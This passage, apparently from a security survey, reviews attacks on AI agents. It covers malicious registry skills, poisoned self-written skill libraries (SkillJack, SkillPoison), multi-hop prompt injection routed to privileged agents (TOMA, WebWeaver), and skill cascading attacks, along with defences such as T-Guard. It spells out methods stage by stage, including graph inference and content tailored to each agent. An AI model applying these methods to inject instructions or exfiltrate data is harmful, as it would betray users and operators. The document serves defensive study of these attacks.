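The attackers chose names to attract particular users. Twenty-nine skills imitated the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool, mostly with random characters added at the end. Another 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. Their professional-looking documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords and other data.

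Most of the malicious skills that researchers have found on ClawHub rely on a false prerequisite that the user or the agent has to install. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes 703 from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) work this way. If the user installs the prerequisite by hand, the agent's resistance to prompt injection makes no difference. Much of the known activity is therefore ordinary malware delivered through a skill, and it comes from a few large campaigns. It reflects what criminals found easy in early 2026, and a much wider range of attacks works in experiments.

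Taking down a listing doesn't necessarily stop the attacker. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that posed as the official ClawHub tool. The malicious skill disappeared from the registry on 3 February, but a variant with a slightly different name was still available and had nearly 100 installations.

Counts of the early-2026 wave vary widely:

- OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* counts 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February.
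- Koi raised its own count to 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%.
- Li and colleagues cite at least 1,184 affected skills in a February campaign.
- Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious.

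These figures appear to describe overlapping sets of skills at different dates, so adding them together would count many skills twice.

### Skills that change after the check

A skill can also be harmless when someone checks it and harmful later. Researchers at the security company Zenity reported such a case on skills.sh, a registry that belongs to the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the sequence of events in July 2026:

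1. On 2 July the attacker registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names close to those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's whole repository, including its skills.
2. By 5 July the copied skills were collecting installs on skills.sh. They were still identical to the originals.
3. On 6 July the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository, but left the skills' own files clean.
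4. On 11 July the attacker added a harmful setup guide to the skills. They reached number eight on the registry's list of trending skills the same day.
5. On 2 August Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

A reviewer who checked the skills on 5 July would have been right to pass them. But a check covers only the files reviewed, and the listing, its name and its install count stay in place when those files change. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The clean copies also helped the attacker by building a reputation that carried over to the harmful version.

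The gap also exists for honest publishers. The threat model in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes attackers who take over a legitimate author's account or repository. A user who trusts that author would have no reason to expect the next version to be dangerous.

An operator can narrow the gap by approving a skill by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, instead of by its name. If a single character of the skill changes, the hash changes, and the software can refuse to load the new version until someone has retested it. But the hash won't reveal a change to a web page that the skill tells the agent to fetch.

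Removing a harmful skill from the registry does not delete installed copies. Users have to delete those by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The article also reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names, apparently reserved for future attacks.

By 2 August the Paperclip family had more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh. The registry counts installs rather than people, and the total combines several related skills, some with nearly 300,000 installs each. If everyone had installed six skills together, the total would represent about 283,000 installations of the set. Some installs date from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean, and installing a skill doesn't mean its harmful code ran. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

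The poisoned skills stayed up for 22 days. Defenders responded much faster when the same attacker published two malicious packages in July on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. They spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

### How many registry skills are malicious

The most careful count comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com and narrowed them down in three stages:

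1. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords, and used GPT-5.2 to look for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords, and recorded its network traffic and file access. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 cases.
3. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both of them judged it so. They confirmed 157.

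The 157 harmful skills make up 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 skills with warning signs were legitimate, such as password managers and security testing tools. The registries later removed all 157, which supports the researchers' judgement. One publisher released 85 of them, each imitating a different brand. Without that publisher the share would be about 0.07%, so the figure depends heavily on whether a single attacker was active.

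The count of 157 is also a minimum. Each container ran for at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waits longer or needs a particular condition would have looked harmless. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classed 1.9% as missed attacks, which would suggest roughly 80 more across all the candidates. A further 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired during the test. How many of those would have done harm is unknown, so the true rate could be well above 0.16%.

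A month earlier, Liu, Wang and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills from the same two registries. They collected 42,447 skills, removed duplicates, very short skills and dead links, and scanned the remaining 31,132 without running them. Their definition of a vulnerability covers deliberate malice, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended any. For example, a skill counts if it doesn't specify the exact version of a library it uses. High-severity patterns, which they consider strong signs of malice, appeared in 5.2% of skills. On a set of hand-labelled skills, the scanner's precision was 86.7%, so about one in eight of its alarms was false.

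Snyk's 13.4% figure, which Yang and colleagues cite, also measures flaws. It is the share of ClawHub skills with a critical security flaw. Some of those skills were malware, but a skill can also have a critical flaw because its author made a mistake. The 0.16% figure counts only skills that behaved maliciously in a test and that two people judged to be intentional abuse. The two figures also come from different registries, and ClawHub was in the middle of a malware wave, so both can be correct.

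Two broader counts of malicious skills are close to the lower figure. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detection tool that flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries. Manual review confirmed 400 of these as malicious, including some in registries that run their own security checks. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the first half of 2026.

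| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Malicious behaviour seen in a test and confirmed by two people | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries | Skills a tool flagged and people confirmed as malicious | 0.27% |
| ESET, in Palmer | 900,000 in public repositories | Skills the company blocked as malicious | about 0.3% |
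| Koi, first count | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills the company judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Snyk, in Yang and colleagues | ClawHub skills | At least one critical flaw, deliberate or not | 13.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | At least one vulnerability of any severity, deliberate or not | 26.1% |

Different definitions explain much of the spread, but not all of it. Koi counted malicious skills, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did, but found a share more than 70 times as high. Malicious skills seem to cluster in particular registries at particular times, so an average over all registries is a poor estimate of the risk to someone who installed an OpenClaw skill in early February 2026.

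Koi, Snyk, ESET, Bitdefender and Zenity sell security products and benefit when customers take the threat seriously. Their figures are still worth considering, and Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check its work. But the academic papers describe their methods in more detail, so their counts are a better basis for estimating how common malicious skills are.

### Skills that agents write themselves

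Some agents learn from experience by writing skills. After finishing a task, such an agent keeps a record of what it did, and later turns useful records into instructions for similar tasks. Nobody has to publish or install anything. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, divide the process into four steps:

1. The software loads an experience e, such as the log of a finished task.
2. A language model condenses it into a skill s, with a name, a description and some code or instructions.
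3. The software saves s in a skill library, separate from the original logs.
4. When a new request q arrives, a router picks the skills in the library that seem relevant to q.

Suppose an attacker slips a misleading log into the agent's records, perhaps through a shared dataset. In the log, an agent archives some invoices and also sends them to an outside server, as if this were a normal part of archiving. The language model that turns the records into reusable skills may keep the upload as a step in the archiving skill. Months later, a user asks the agent to archive some contracts, the router picks that skill, and the agent sends the contracts to the same server.

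The agent only learned from the log, but it treats the skill as an instruction and trusts it as much as its other skills. The agent's own software changed the skill library, without the attacker ever having access to it. The skill remains even if the log is later deleted.

### SkillJack

Ying and colleagues tested this on two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the only model. They wrote 65 poisoned logs that presented a harmful action as routine work, in four categories: data theft, excessive permissions, unauthorised transfers and lasting backdoors. The test also included 65 logs that described similar actions in openly malicious terms and 20 clean logs.

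SkillX produced skills from essentially all the logs. When Anything2Skill read the logs as documents, it produced skills from 27 of the 65 disguised logs (41.5%) and from none of the openly malicious ones. A language model asked to detect malicious content flagged the finished skills less often than the logs they came from.

The researchers then checked whether new requests would lead to the poisoned skills. For 56.2% of 32 requests related to the attacks and 20.0% of 15 unrelated ones, SkillX's router picked a skill that the researchers' detectors judged harmful. For Anything2Skill, the rate was 89.2% across 65 related requests.

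These rates are weaker evidence about real deployments than they seem. Of the 356 skills in the SkillX library, 305 were poisoned, so a router that picked at random would have chosen a poisoned one 86% of the time. The Anything2Skill library contained only the 30 skills made from poisoned logs, so there were no clean ones to choose. "Success" also meant only that the system selected a harmful skill. In a small extra check, the model wrote code with dangerous calls for three of four poisoned tasks, but nobody ran that code against a live service.

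The deletion finding rests on firmer reasoning, although the sample is small. On 25 tasks, the poisoned skills triggered 40.0% of the time before the researchers deleted the original logs and 32.0% afterwards. The paper's 80% persistence rate is the ratio of these two figures, or eight tasks out of ten. Putting the poisoned log directly into the agent's context worked more often, at 68.0%, but an operator can end that attack by deleting the log.

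Ying and colleagues therefore recommend recording which experiences each skill came from, so that an operator who deletes a bad log can find and remove the skills derived from it. They tried two other defences on SkillX. Reviewing skills before they entered the library lowered the trigger rate to one task in 15, and monitoring the agent's actions lowered it to zero. With both defences, the rate was two in 15, but with so few tasks these differences could easily be chance.

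### SkillPoison

An attacker may not need any harmful logs. Suppose the FileManager from the price-list example has several times deleted every file more than two years old, and was right to each time because the files were withdrawn price lists. The skill "delete files more than two years old" would accurately summarize those experiences, but an agent that followed it would also delete the company's old contracts.

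Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, turn this kind of overgeneralisation into an attack. The attacker picks a behaviour p* that is right in some situations, Γ*, and wrong in others. The attack has worked if the finished skill contains p* and applies it in at least one situation outside Γ*. It proceeds in three steps:

1. The attacker selects genuine logs in which p* occurred, affected the result and helped to complete the task correctly.
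2. The attacker attaches a note to each log that credits p* with the success.
3. The attacker chooses logs from several kinds of task, so that p* looks like a general rule.

Every log is real and passes verification. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can choose which logs the system learns from and add notes, but can't alter the logs or the finished skill.

The tests covered two systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, again with DeepSeek-v4-flash and with 15 experiences per test. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the HANS dataset), to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing (PAWS), and to write data-analysis code (DS1000). An attack counts as successful here when it produces the wrong result that the attacker's rule was meant to cause.

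| System and task | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill, HANS | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| AutoSkill, PAWS | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| AutoSkill, DS1000 | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Trace2Skill, HANS | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Trace2Skill, PAWS | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
| Trace2Skill, DS1000 | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

The paper's abstract gives only the highest of six results, 95.7%. On the same task, the rate with the other system was 17.9%. One difference is that Trace2Skill loads its skills in advance while AutoSkill searches for relevant ones, but the tests don't show whether this caused the gap. With Trace2Skill, increasing the number of experiences from five to 15 raised the attack's success rate on HANS from 34.0% to 71.1%.

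The notes are essential to the attack in some settings. When Zhang and colleagues left them out on AutoSkill, accuracy under attack was 96.0% on HANS and 90.5% on PAWS, no worse than without an attack. A system that doesn't accept outside comments on its logs might stop much of this attack, though removing the notes barely helped on DS1000. The harm in these tests was limited to wrong answers and faulty code. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the method could produce a skill that deletes contracts.

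Zhang and colleagues also tried SkillJack on their two systems. The complete harmful behaviour ended up in a skill in three of nine attempts on Trace2Skill and in none of nine on AutoSkill. In their main comparison, on the three datasets above, SkillJack's success rate ranged from 12.4% to 84.4%. An attack that works on one skill-writing system may therefore fail on another.

### When several agents share a library

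Teams of agents could save effort by sharing a skill library, so that each agent benefits from what the others have learned. The library would connect the agents in a way that the usual message graph doesn't show. If four agents can all add and load skills, each can influence the other three, which makes 12 possible paths even if the agents pass messages in a chain.

In the price-list example, hostile text on the supplier's page normally has to pass through the Supervisor and the Planner to reach the FileManager. If the agents share a skill library, the log of the Browser's visit could become a skill that the FileManager loads weeks later. The Browser, which has the most contact with outsiders, would in effect be writing instructions for the FileManager, which has the most power. No message would pass between them, so a message filter would have nothing to inspect.

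SkillJack, SkillPoison and the registry studies didn't measure how often this would happen. Ying and colleagues mention that a poisoned log could get in through a shared pool of experiences, but they didn't test a group of agents with a common library. Li and colleagues list the spread of harm between agents as a threat, based on public evidence rather than their own experiment.

Sharing a skill library among agents could increase or reduce the harm from a bad skill. The skill could reach more agents, including some with tools that the first agent lacked. But a library fed by many honest agents would contain more good skills to compete with the bad one. The existing tests can't show which effect is larger, because poisoned skills made up most or all of the libraries in SkillJack, and SkillPoison let the attacker choose the experiences.

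## Routing an instruction from an exposed agent to a privileged one

An attacker who can't get a skill into an agent's library can still reach that agent through the messages agents send each other. In the price-list example, suppose the attacker wants the FileManager to delete a folder of contracts. The attacker edits the supplier's website to add text that presents this deletion as part of the clean-up. The text takes the same three hops as the supplier's notice did. The Browser mentions the folder in its report, the Planner includes it in the plan, and the FileManager receives an instruction to delete it.

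The request looks more legitimate with each hop. It starts as a stranger's claim on the website, reaches the Supervisor as a finding by the Browser, and reaches the FileManager as an order from the Planner. The attacker never contacts the FileManager, and nothing in the FileManager's instruction shows that it began on a website unless the system records where each step of a plan came from.

Injected text often doesn't get that far, because agents summarise, reword and leave things out. When Liang and colleagues tried an existing pop-up attack on LangManus, the harmful command got into the Browser but never reached an agent that could have acted on it. They designed the topology-aware multi-hop attack (TOMA) to overcome this. It has four stages:

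1. Infer the graph. The attacker sends requests through the system's public interface and studies the final answers for clues about which agents exist, what they do and who passes work to whom.
2. Choose an entry agent and a target. The entry agent has to read material from outside, such as web pages. The target should be able to run commands or change files.
3. Choose a path. The attacker simulates how hostile content would spread through the inferred graph and picks the route with the highest score.
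4. Shape the content. Working backwards from the target, the attacker prepares a part for each agent on the path, so that passing the rest along looks like that agent's normal job. The attacker then plants the result where the entry agent will read it.

An attacker who could edit the supplier's page but not send requests to the system would have to skip the first stage and guess at the rest.

### How much an attacker can learn about the graph

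Liang and colleagues tested the first stage on all five topologies in Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, with every agent running GPT-4o. Their method combines answers from several rounds of questions and takes the majority answer when they conflict. A language model then fills in obvious gaps.

They scored the inferred graphs with a measure called F1, which penalises both missed items and invented ones:

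F1 = 2 × correct items / (reported items + real items)

For example, if a chain has six links and an attacker finds five of them but wrongly reports one other, the F1 score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83. TOMA's average F1 was 0.944 for agents and 0.939 for links, and the combined score averaged 0.941. Chains were the easiest to reconstruct, at 0.98 to 1.00, and stars were the hardest, at about 0.90 or 0.91. Liang and colleagues conclude that keeping the graph secret offers weaker protection than operators assume.

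That conclusion may depend on how freely agents describe themselves. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents an earlier method that extracts a system's design in fewer than ten queries on average. In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this method's accuracy fell almost to zero once a filter kept agents' identifiers out of their messages. TOMA also gets agents to identify themselves, so the same filter might make it less effective, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test TOMA.

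Their own attack, WebWeaver, doesn't need identifiers. It assumes that the attacker already controls one agent, as a university might if it contributed an agent to a joint research project. The attacker knows which agents take part but not who talks to whom, and has sample dialogues from a separate system to learn from. Agents with different roles write differently, so Xiong and colleagues could train a classifier to recognise the sender of a message from its text alone. Its F1 was between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. The attacker runs this classifier on the messages that the compromised agent receives to identify that agent's neighbours.

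To see further, the attacker can have the compromised agent ask its neighbours for their message histories and ask them to pass the request on. If they refuse, WebWeaver has a passive version that guesses the rest of the graph with a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible graph remains. Left to itself, it might overwrite what the attacker already knows. Xiong and colleagues prevent this with a grid M, which has a one for each pair of agents whose status is known and a zero for every other pair. After each step they combine the model's guess with the known part:

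new graph = (1 − M) × model's guess + M × known part

The multiplication works entry by entry, so the model fills in only the unknown pairs.

| | TOMA | WebWeaver |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Public interface only | One agent inside the system |
| Known in advance | Nothing | Which agents take part, plus sample dialogues |
| What the attacker recovers | Agents, their roles and the direction of each link | Links without their direction |
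| Models behind the agents | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Gemma 2 9B |
| F1 | 0.90 to 1.00 for agents and links combined | 0.87 to 1.00 active, 0.79 to 0.82 passive, for links only |

The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because WebWeaver's attacker starts with the list of agents and TOMA's has to find it. The active version of WebWeaver missed some links but reported no false ones. Xiong and colleagues tested it with five to 20 agents and found no decline in accuracy as the number grew. They used small open models from 2024 and didn't try the attack on a live collaboration.

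### Hiding the graph

The attack is much more effective when the attacker knows the graph. Liang and colleagues also ran TOMA without the first stage, so that the entry agent spread the attacker's content in every direction. With GPT-4o, the average success rate for harmful instructions fell from 46% to under 5%. Part of that drop is probably because the attacker also lacked information about the agents' roles, which it needs to write something suitable for each agent.

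Operators therefore have a reason to hide the graph, and two defences from 2026 try to hide it with false evidence. Their designers tested both against CIA, an attack that infers a link between two agents when one's output seems to depend on the other's.

*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps the real graph for the work itself but rewrites what outsiders can see so that it fits a different graph. In tests on four datasets, CIA's F1 was between 0.39 and 0.52 under this defence, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 under simpler defences borrowed from work on prompt injection. Even under this defence, CIA would rank a real link above an absent one 64% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

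*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has already obtained the real messages, for example through a memory leak, so it is too late to rewrite them. Its defence adds at most three fake links and sends plausible messages along them, chosen to have little effect on the agents that receive them. With this defence, CIA's F1 fell from over 0.87 to 0.62. When GPT-5.4 tried to infer the graph from the messages, its F1 fell from over 0.62 to below 0.38.

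Cheung and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the fake messages and removed suspicious ones before inferring the graph. The attacker's filters also removed many real messages, and CIA's F1 dropped further, to about 0.50. The defence used roughly 1,000 extra tokens for three fake links and mostly left the system's accuracy unchanged. The exception was a set of graduate-level science questions in a star network, where accuracy fell by about two percentage points and the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than five.

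Both studies measured how well an attacker could reconstruct the graph, but neither tested an attack on the protected system. An attacker with a half-correct graph might still find a route to the FileManager.

### Choosing a route

For the third stage, Liang and colleagues model the spread of hostile content much as one might model an infection. Each agent i has a contamination level cᵢ between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). The entry agent starts at 1 and the others at 0. At each step t, the model updates every agent's level in two parts:

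uᵢ(t) = (average of cⱼ(t − 1) over all agents j that send messages to i)^p

cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − cᵢ(t − 1)) × uᵢ(t)

The influence uᵢ is the fraction of the agent's remaining clean part that becomes contaminated in that step. Setting the exponent p above 1 weakens the influence of neighbours that are mildly contaminated or outnumbered by clean ones.

Suppose p is 1.4 and three agents send messages to the Planner. One stays fully contaminated and the other two stay clean. The average is 1/3, so the influence is (1/3)^1.4, and the Planner's level after one step is about 0.215. In each later step, the same fraction of its remaining clean part becomes contaminated, which brings the level to 0.215 + 0.785 × 0.215 = 0.38 after two steps and 0.52 after three. If two of the three senders were contaminated, the Planner would reach 0.57 in one step.

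Contamination can't fall under this rule. Even an agent with one contaminated sender and many clean ones drifts towards a level of 1 if the simulation runs long enough. Liang and colleagues stop the simulation once contamination no longer reaches new agents, so the final levels partly reflect how long each agent has been exposed. In their ten-agent illustration, the target's level is 0.14 when the simulation stops after five steps, and it would rise with more steps.

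The attacker then scores each possible route by adding up the contamination levels of the agents on it. Each level counts for less the further the agent is from the entry, by a factor δ for every hop:

score = sum of δ^d × cᵢ, where d is the number of hops from the entry agent to agent i

This scoring can favour long routes. In the mesh that Liang and colleagues tested, the shortest route from entry to target takes three hops, but the model selected a six-hop route. With δ at 0.9 and the levels the model predicts for this mesh when p is 1.4, the three-hop route scores 3.44 and the six-hop route scores 5.01.

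A detour seems like a bad idea, since every extra hop is another chance for the text to get lost. In practice it helped. When Liang and colleagues used the shortest route instead, the success rate fell by 12 to 34 percentage points in the mesh and the star. It barely changed in the other topologies, where there was often only one route to choose. Their explanation is that hostile content builds up over several rounds of messages, so a route through heavily contaminated agents can work better than a direct one. (A pure star has only one route between two outer agents, so their star presumably had some extra links.)

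Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Under Siege*, treat routing more like sending water through pipes. Each link can carry a limited number of tokens per exchange. Some links also have a safety filter, which the model represents as a risk cost for every token sent. The attacker knows part of the graph and can divide the text among several routes. The aim is to get as many tokens as possible to the target at the lowest total risk, which mathematicians call a minimum-cost maximum-flow problem. If f(u, v) is the number of tokens sent from agent u to agent v, the attacker minimises

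sum over all links of risk(u, v) × f(u, v)

subject to two conditions: no link carries more than its capacity, and every agent between the entry and the target sends on exactly as much as it receives.

For example, suppose the Browser can send the Supervisor up to 400 tokens, so at most 400 can reach the target. The Supervisor can send up to 300 through the Planner, whose unfiltered links add no cost, and up to 300 through a reviewer at a cost of 0.5 per token. Sending 300 through the Planner and 100 through the reviewer costs 50, whereas filling the reviewer's route first would cost 150. An operator can run the same calculation to find the unfiltered links most useful to an attacker.

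The model by Liang and colleagues leaves out capacity limits and filters. In the model by Khan and colleagues, text arrives unchanged, so it poorly describes agents that summarise what they receive.

### How well the contamination model fits

Liang and colleagues tested their model by making compromised entry agents broadcast an instruction through Magentic-One, again with GPT-4o. They measured how similar in meaning each agent's output was to the original instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over five runs. The table compares some of these measurements with the model's predictions for two values of the exponent.

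| Network and agent | Measured | Predicted, p = 1.4 | Predicted, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, agent 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chain, agent 7 (target) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree, agent 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Tree, agent 5 (target) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Star, agent 5 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Star, agent 7 (target) | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Mesh, agent 8 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Mesh, agent 10 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

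The model ranks the agents within a network well. In the tree, the star and the mesh, the agents with the lowest predicted contamination levels also had the lowest measured ones. It predicts the levels themselves less reliably. In the tree, every exponent that Liang and colleagues tried gives too high a level for agent 4. For agent 5, an exponent of 1 gives too high a level and an exponent of 1.4 gives too low a level.

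The rule breaks down most clearly in the chain, where each agent receives messages from only one other. Once the sender's contamination reaches 1, its influence is 1^p, which equals 1 for any p, so the receiver jumps to 1 in a single step. Under the model, every agent in a chain therefore becomes fully contaminated, however long the chain is.

The measured similarity at the end of the seven-agent chain was high, so most of the instruction's meaning survived six hops. But in the full attack, the last agent in a chain carried out the instruction in only 40% to 70% of attempts. An agent can receive an instruction intact and still refuse it, which the model doesn't represent. An agent that repeated an instruction in order to reject it could also score highly on the similarity measure.

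The model also predicts poorly which network is safest. It predicts a level of 1.00 for the target in the chain and 0.08 for the target in the star, yet attacks succeeded somewhat more often in stars. The comparison isn't exact, because the full attack used tailored content rather than a broadcast. An operator could reasonably use the model to decide which agents in a system to protect first, but not to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

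### How often the full attack works

Each test system for the full attack included a privileged agent, which could change files and run shell commands but took messages only from other agents. The user asked the system either to summarise a web page or to explain a code repository. The attacker tried to make the privileged agent take an irrelevant but harmless action, such as running a diagnostic command, or a harmful one, such as deleting files. The three frameworks, five topologies, three models, two user tasks and two attacker goals made 180 combinations, and Liang and colleagues ran each one 50 times.

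The success rates ranged from 40% to 78%. The table gives the average of the published rates for each model. The last column is the target's rate divided by the entry agent's.

| Model and goal | Entry agent passes the instruction on | Target carries it out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, irrelevant action | 69% | 53% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, harmful action | 65% | 46% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, irrelevant action | 77% | 61% | 79% |
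| DeepSeek-R1, harmful action | 73% | 53% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, irrelevant action | 87% | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, harmful action | 83% | 62% | 75% |

Instructions that got past the entry agent usually succeeded. In the seven-agent chain with GPT-4o, harmful instructions got past the entry agent about 65% of the time and succeeded 41% of the time. If the six later agents were all equally likely to stop an instruction, each let through about 93% of those that reached it. GPT-4o was thus much more likely to stop a harmful instruction on a web page or in a document than one in another agent's message. Liang and colleagues attribute this to agents accepting each other's output without checking it. The attacker had also tailored the content to each agent, which would have helped.

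Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most vulnerable model at both points. Liang and colleagues think this is because it follows instructions more closely. GPT-4o was the most resistant.

The version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and the other two models from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced all three. Rates for current models could be higher if they follow instructions more closely and so relay attacks more faithfully, or lower if they recognise and stop more attacks. The poisoned-skill tests by Ning and colleagues showed that newer models differ greatly from one another.

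The often-quoted rate of 85% comes from a smaller test on two existing applications. GPT-Researcher writes research reports with eight agents, and TradingAgents analyses stocks with twelve. Liang and colleagues devised ten scenarios for each, and the attack worked in nine for GPT-Researcher and eight for TradingAgents. Success meant biasing a report or skewing a decision to buy or sell, rather than running a command. In one scenario, TradingAgents stored a contaminated analysis in its memory and later used it when analysing an unrelated stock.

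The attacker could also revise the content up to ten times in each scenario. The 17 successful attacks took three to six rounds, so none would have succeeded with only two tries. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that real applications are easier to attack than the test systems.

In two of the three failures, the hostile content ended up in a stored file that no agent read again. In the third, the input was mainly numerical stock indicators, which left little room for instructions. An operator can restrict inputs in a similar way. For example, if an agent needs only dates and prices from a website, the software can pass on those values and drop the surrounding text.

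### T-Guard

Liang and colleagues also propose a defence, T-Guard, which uses their contamination model to decide which agents to trust. It works in four steps:

1. A validator checks agents that read outside material. For a web page, it takes a screenshot, extracts and summarises the text, and compares this summary with the agent's own. If the two differ too much, it raises an alert.
2. T-Guard sets that agent's contamination to 1 and simulates how it would spread. Each agent's trust is 1 minus its contamination.
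3. It finds the least trusted agent and selects that agent's most contaminated neighbour as a guard.
4. It restricts the guard. If the guard's contamination is above 0.8, T-Guard blocks all its operations. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it allows only low-risk ones, and at lower levels it just keeps a log.

In the price-list example, an alert at the Browser would make the Supervisor the guard, because the Supervisor is the Browser's only neighbour. The prototype uses a slower spreading rule that has no exponent, multiplies each increase by 0.05 and runs for up to 100 steps. On this four-agent chain, that rule would raise the Supervisor's contamination above 0.9, so T-Guard would block everything the Supervisor does. That would stop the attack but also the price-list job.

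The prototype also relies on each agent to look up its own restrictions in a shared file before acting, rather than having outside software enforce them.

In tests on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, T-Guard lowered the average attack success rate from 48.4% to 5.2%, a reduction of about 89%. The paper's figure of 94.8% blocked is 100 minus 5.2, so it includes attacks that would have failed without T-Guard. On average, T-Guard blocked an attack within about a second.

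It also added little overhead. It reduced the number of requests the system could handle by 8.2%, raised processor load by 6.7% and memory use by 10.6%, and added about 31 milliseconds of delay. With five times as many requests per second, it reduced capacity by 11.2% and added 58 milliseconds of delay.

False alarms may interrupt legitimate tasks as well as use computing time. The validator caught about 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of clean inputs. Half of the inputs in this test were attacks, a far higher share than most systems would receive. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 40 would be real. Liang and colleagues report T-Guard's effect on speed but not on the benign success rate, so it isn't clear how much useful work a protected system would still do.

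The T-Guard paper describes the defence as effective against adaptive threats, but it reports no test in which the attacker knew of the defence and tried to get around it. Such an attacker would concentrate on the validator, because T-Guard restricts no agent until the validator raises an alert.

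## Attacks that need several skills or several agents at once

In the attacks described so far, the whole harmful instruction is in one place, such as a skill, a log or a web page, where a good enough check could find it before it does any damage. An attacker can also split an attack across several skills, messages or agents. Each part then has a plausible purpose of its own, and the damage occurs only when the system combines them.

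### Harm spread over several skills

Suppose an agent uses three skills to review prescriptions for a doctor. One extracts the patient's medication history, another checks it for dangerous drug interactions, and the last writes a summary. An attacker edits all three. The history skill now plays down drugs that the patient stopped taking recently, the checking skill gives interactions with those drugs a lower severity, and the summary skill leaves out low-priority alerts. A reasonable developer might have made any one of these changes, but together they remove a warning about a severe interaction before the doctor sees it.

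Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, use this example to introduce skill cascading attacks. Their definition has three conditions, based on a score h between 0 and 1 for how harmful the agent's output is:

- Every modified skill passes a security review when the reviewer sees only that skill.
- With all the modified skills installed, h exceeds a threshold τ for at least one realistic request.
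- If the user restores the original version of any one skill, h falls to ε or less, where ε is far below τ.

The attack works because an agent's skills share one context window. The model treats what it wrote under one skill as reliable input for the next. In a *causal* cascade, such as the prescription example, each skill builds on the altered output of the one before. In a *compositional* cascade, the skills don't depend on each other. Each adds a nearly harmless fragment, and the harm comes from the combination of fragments in the final answer. A *hybrid* cascade includes both a chain of dependent skills and independent fragments.

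The attacker has to control at least two skills on the same agent but can't change the model, the system prompt, other people's skills or the user's request. Getting several skills installed together may be easier than it sounds, because a publisher can offer them as a suite that the user approves once. Zhu and colleagues say they don't know how often this happens in practice. They tested only single agents with several skills, but three agents with one skill each could pass the same distorted results along in messages.

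### The 213 validated cases

Zhu and colleagues wrote SkillCascade, a program that builds test cases with five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents look for groups of ClawHub skills that a user might plausibly need for one task, modify the skills, review each modified skill separately, write requests and input files, and judge the results. If a case fails, the program sends it back to the stage that caused the failure. Three people then checked each candidate case, and the benchmark includes only cases that all three accepted. It has 213 cases from ten domains, with an average of 3.25 skills per case. The harms include distorted results, biased recommendations, leaked data and actions that the user didn't request.

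The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in three agent products. Each figure is an average over three runs per case.

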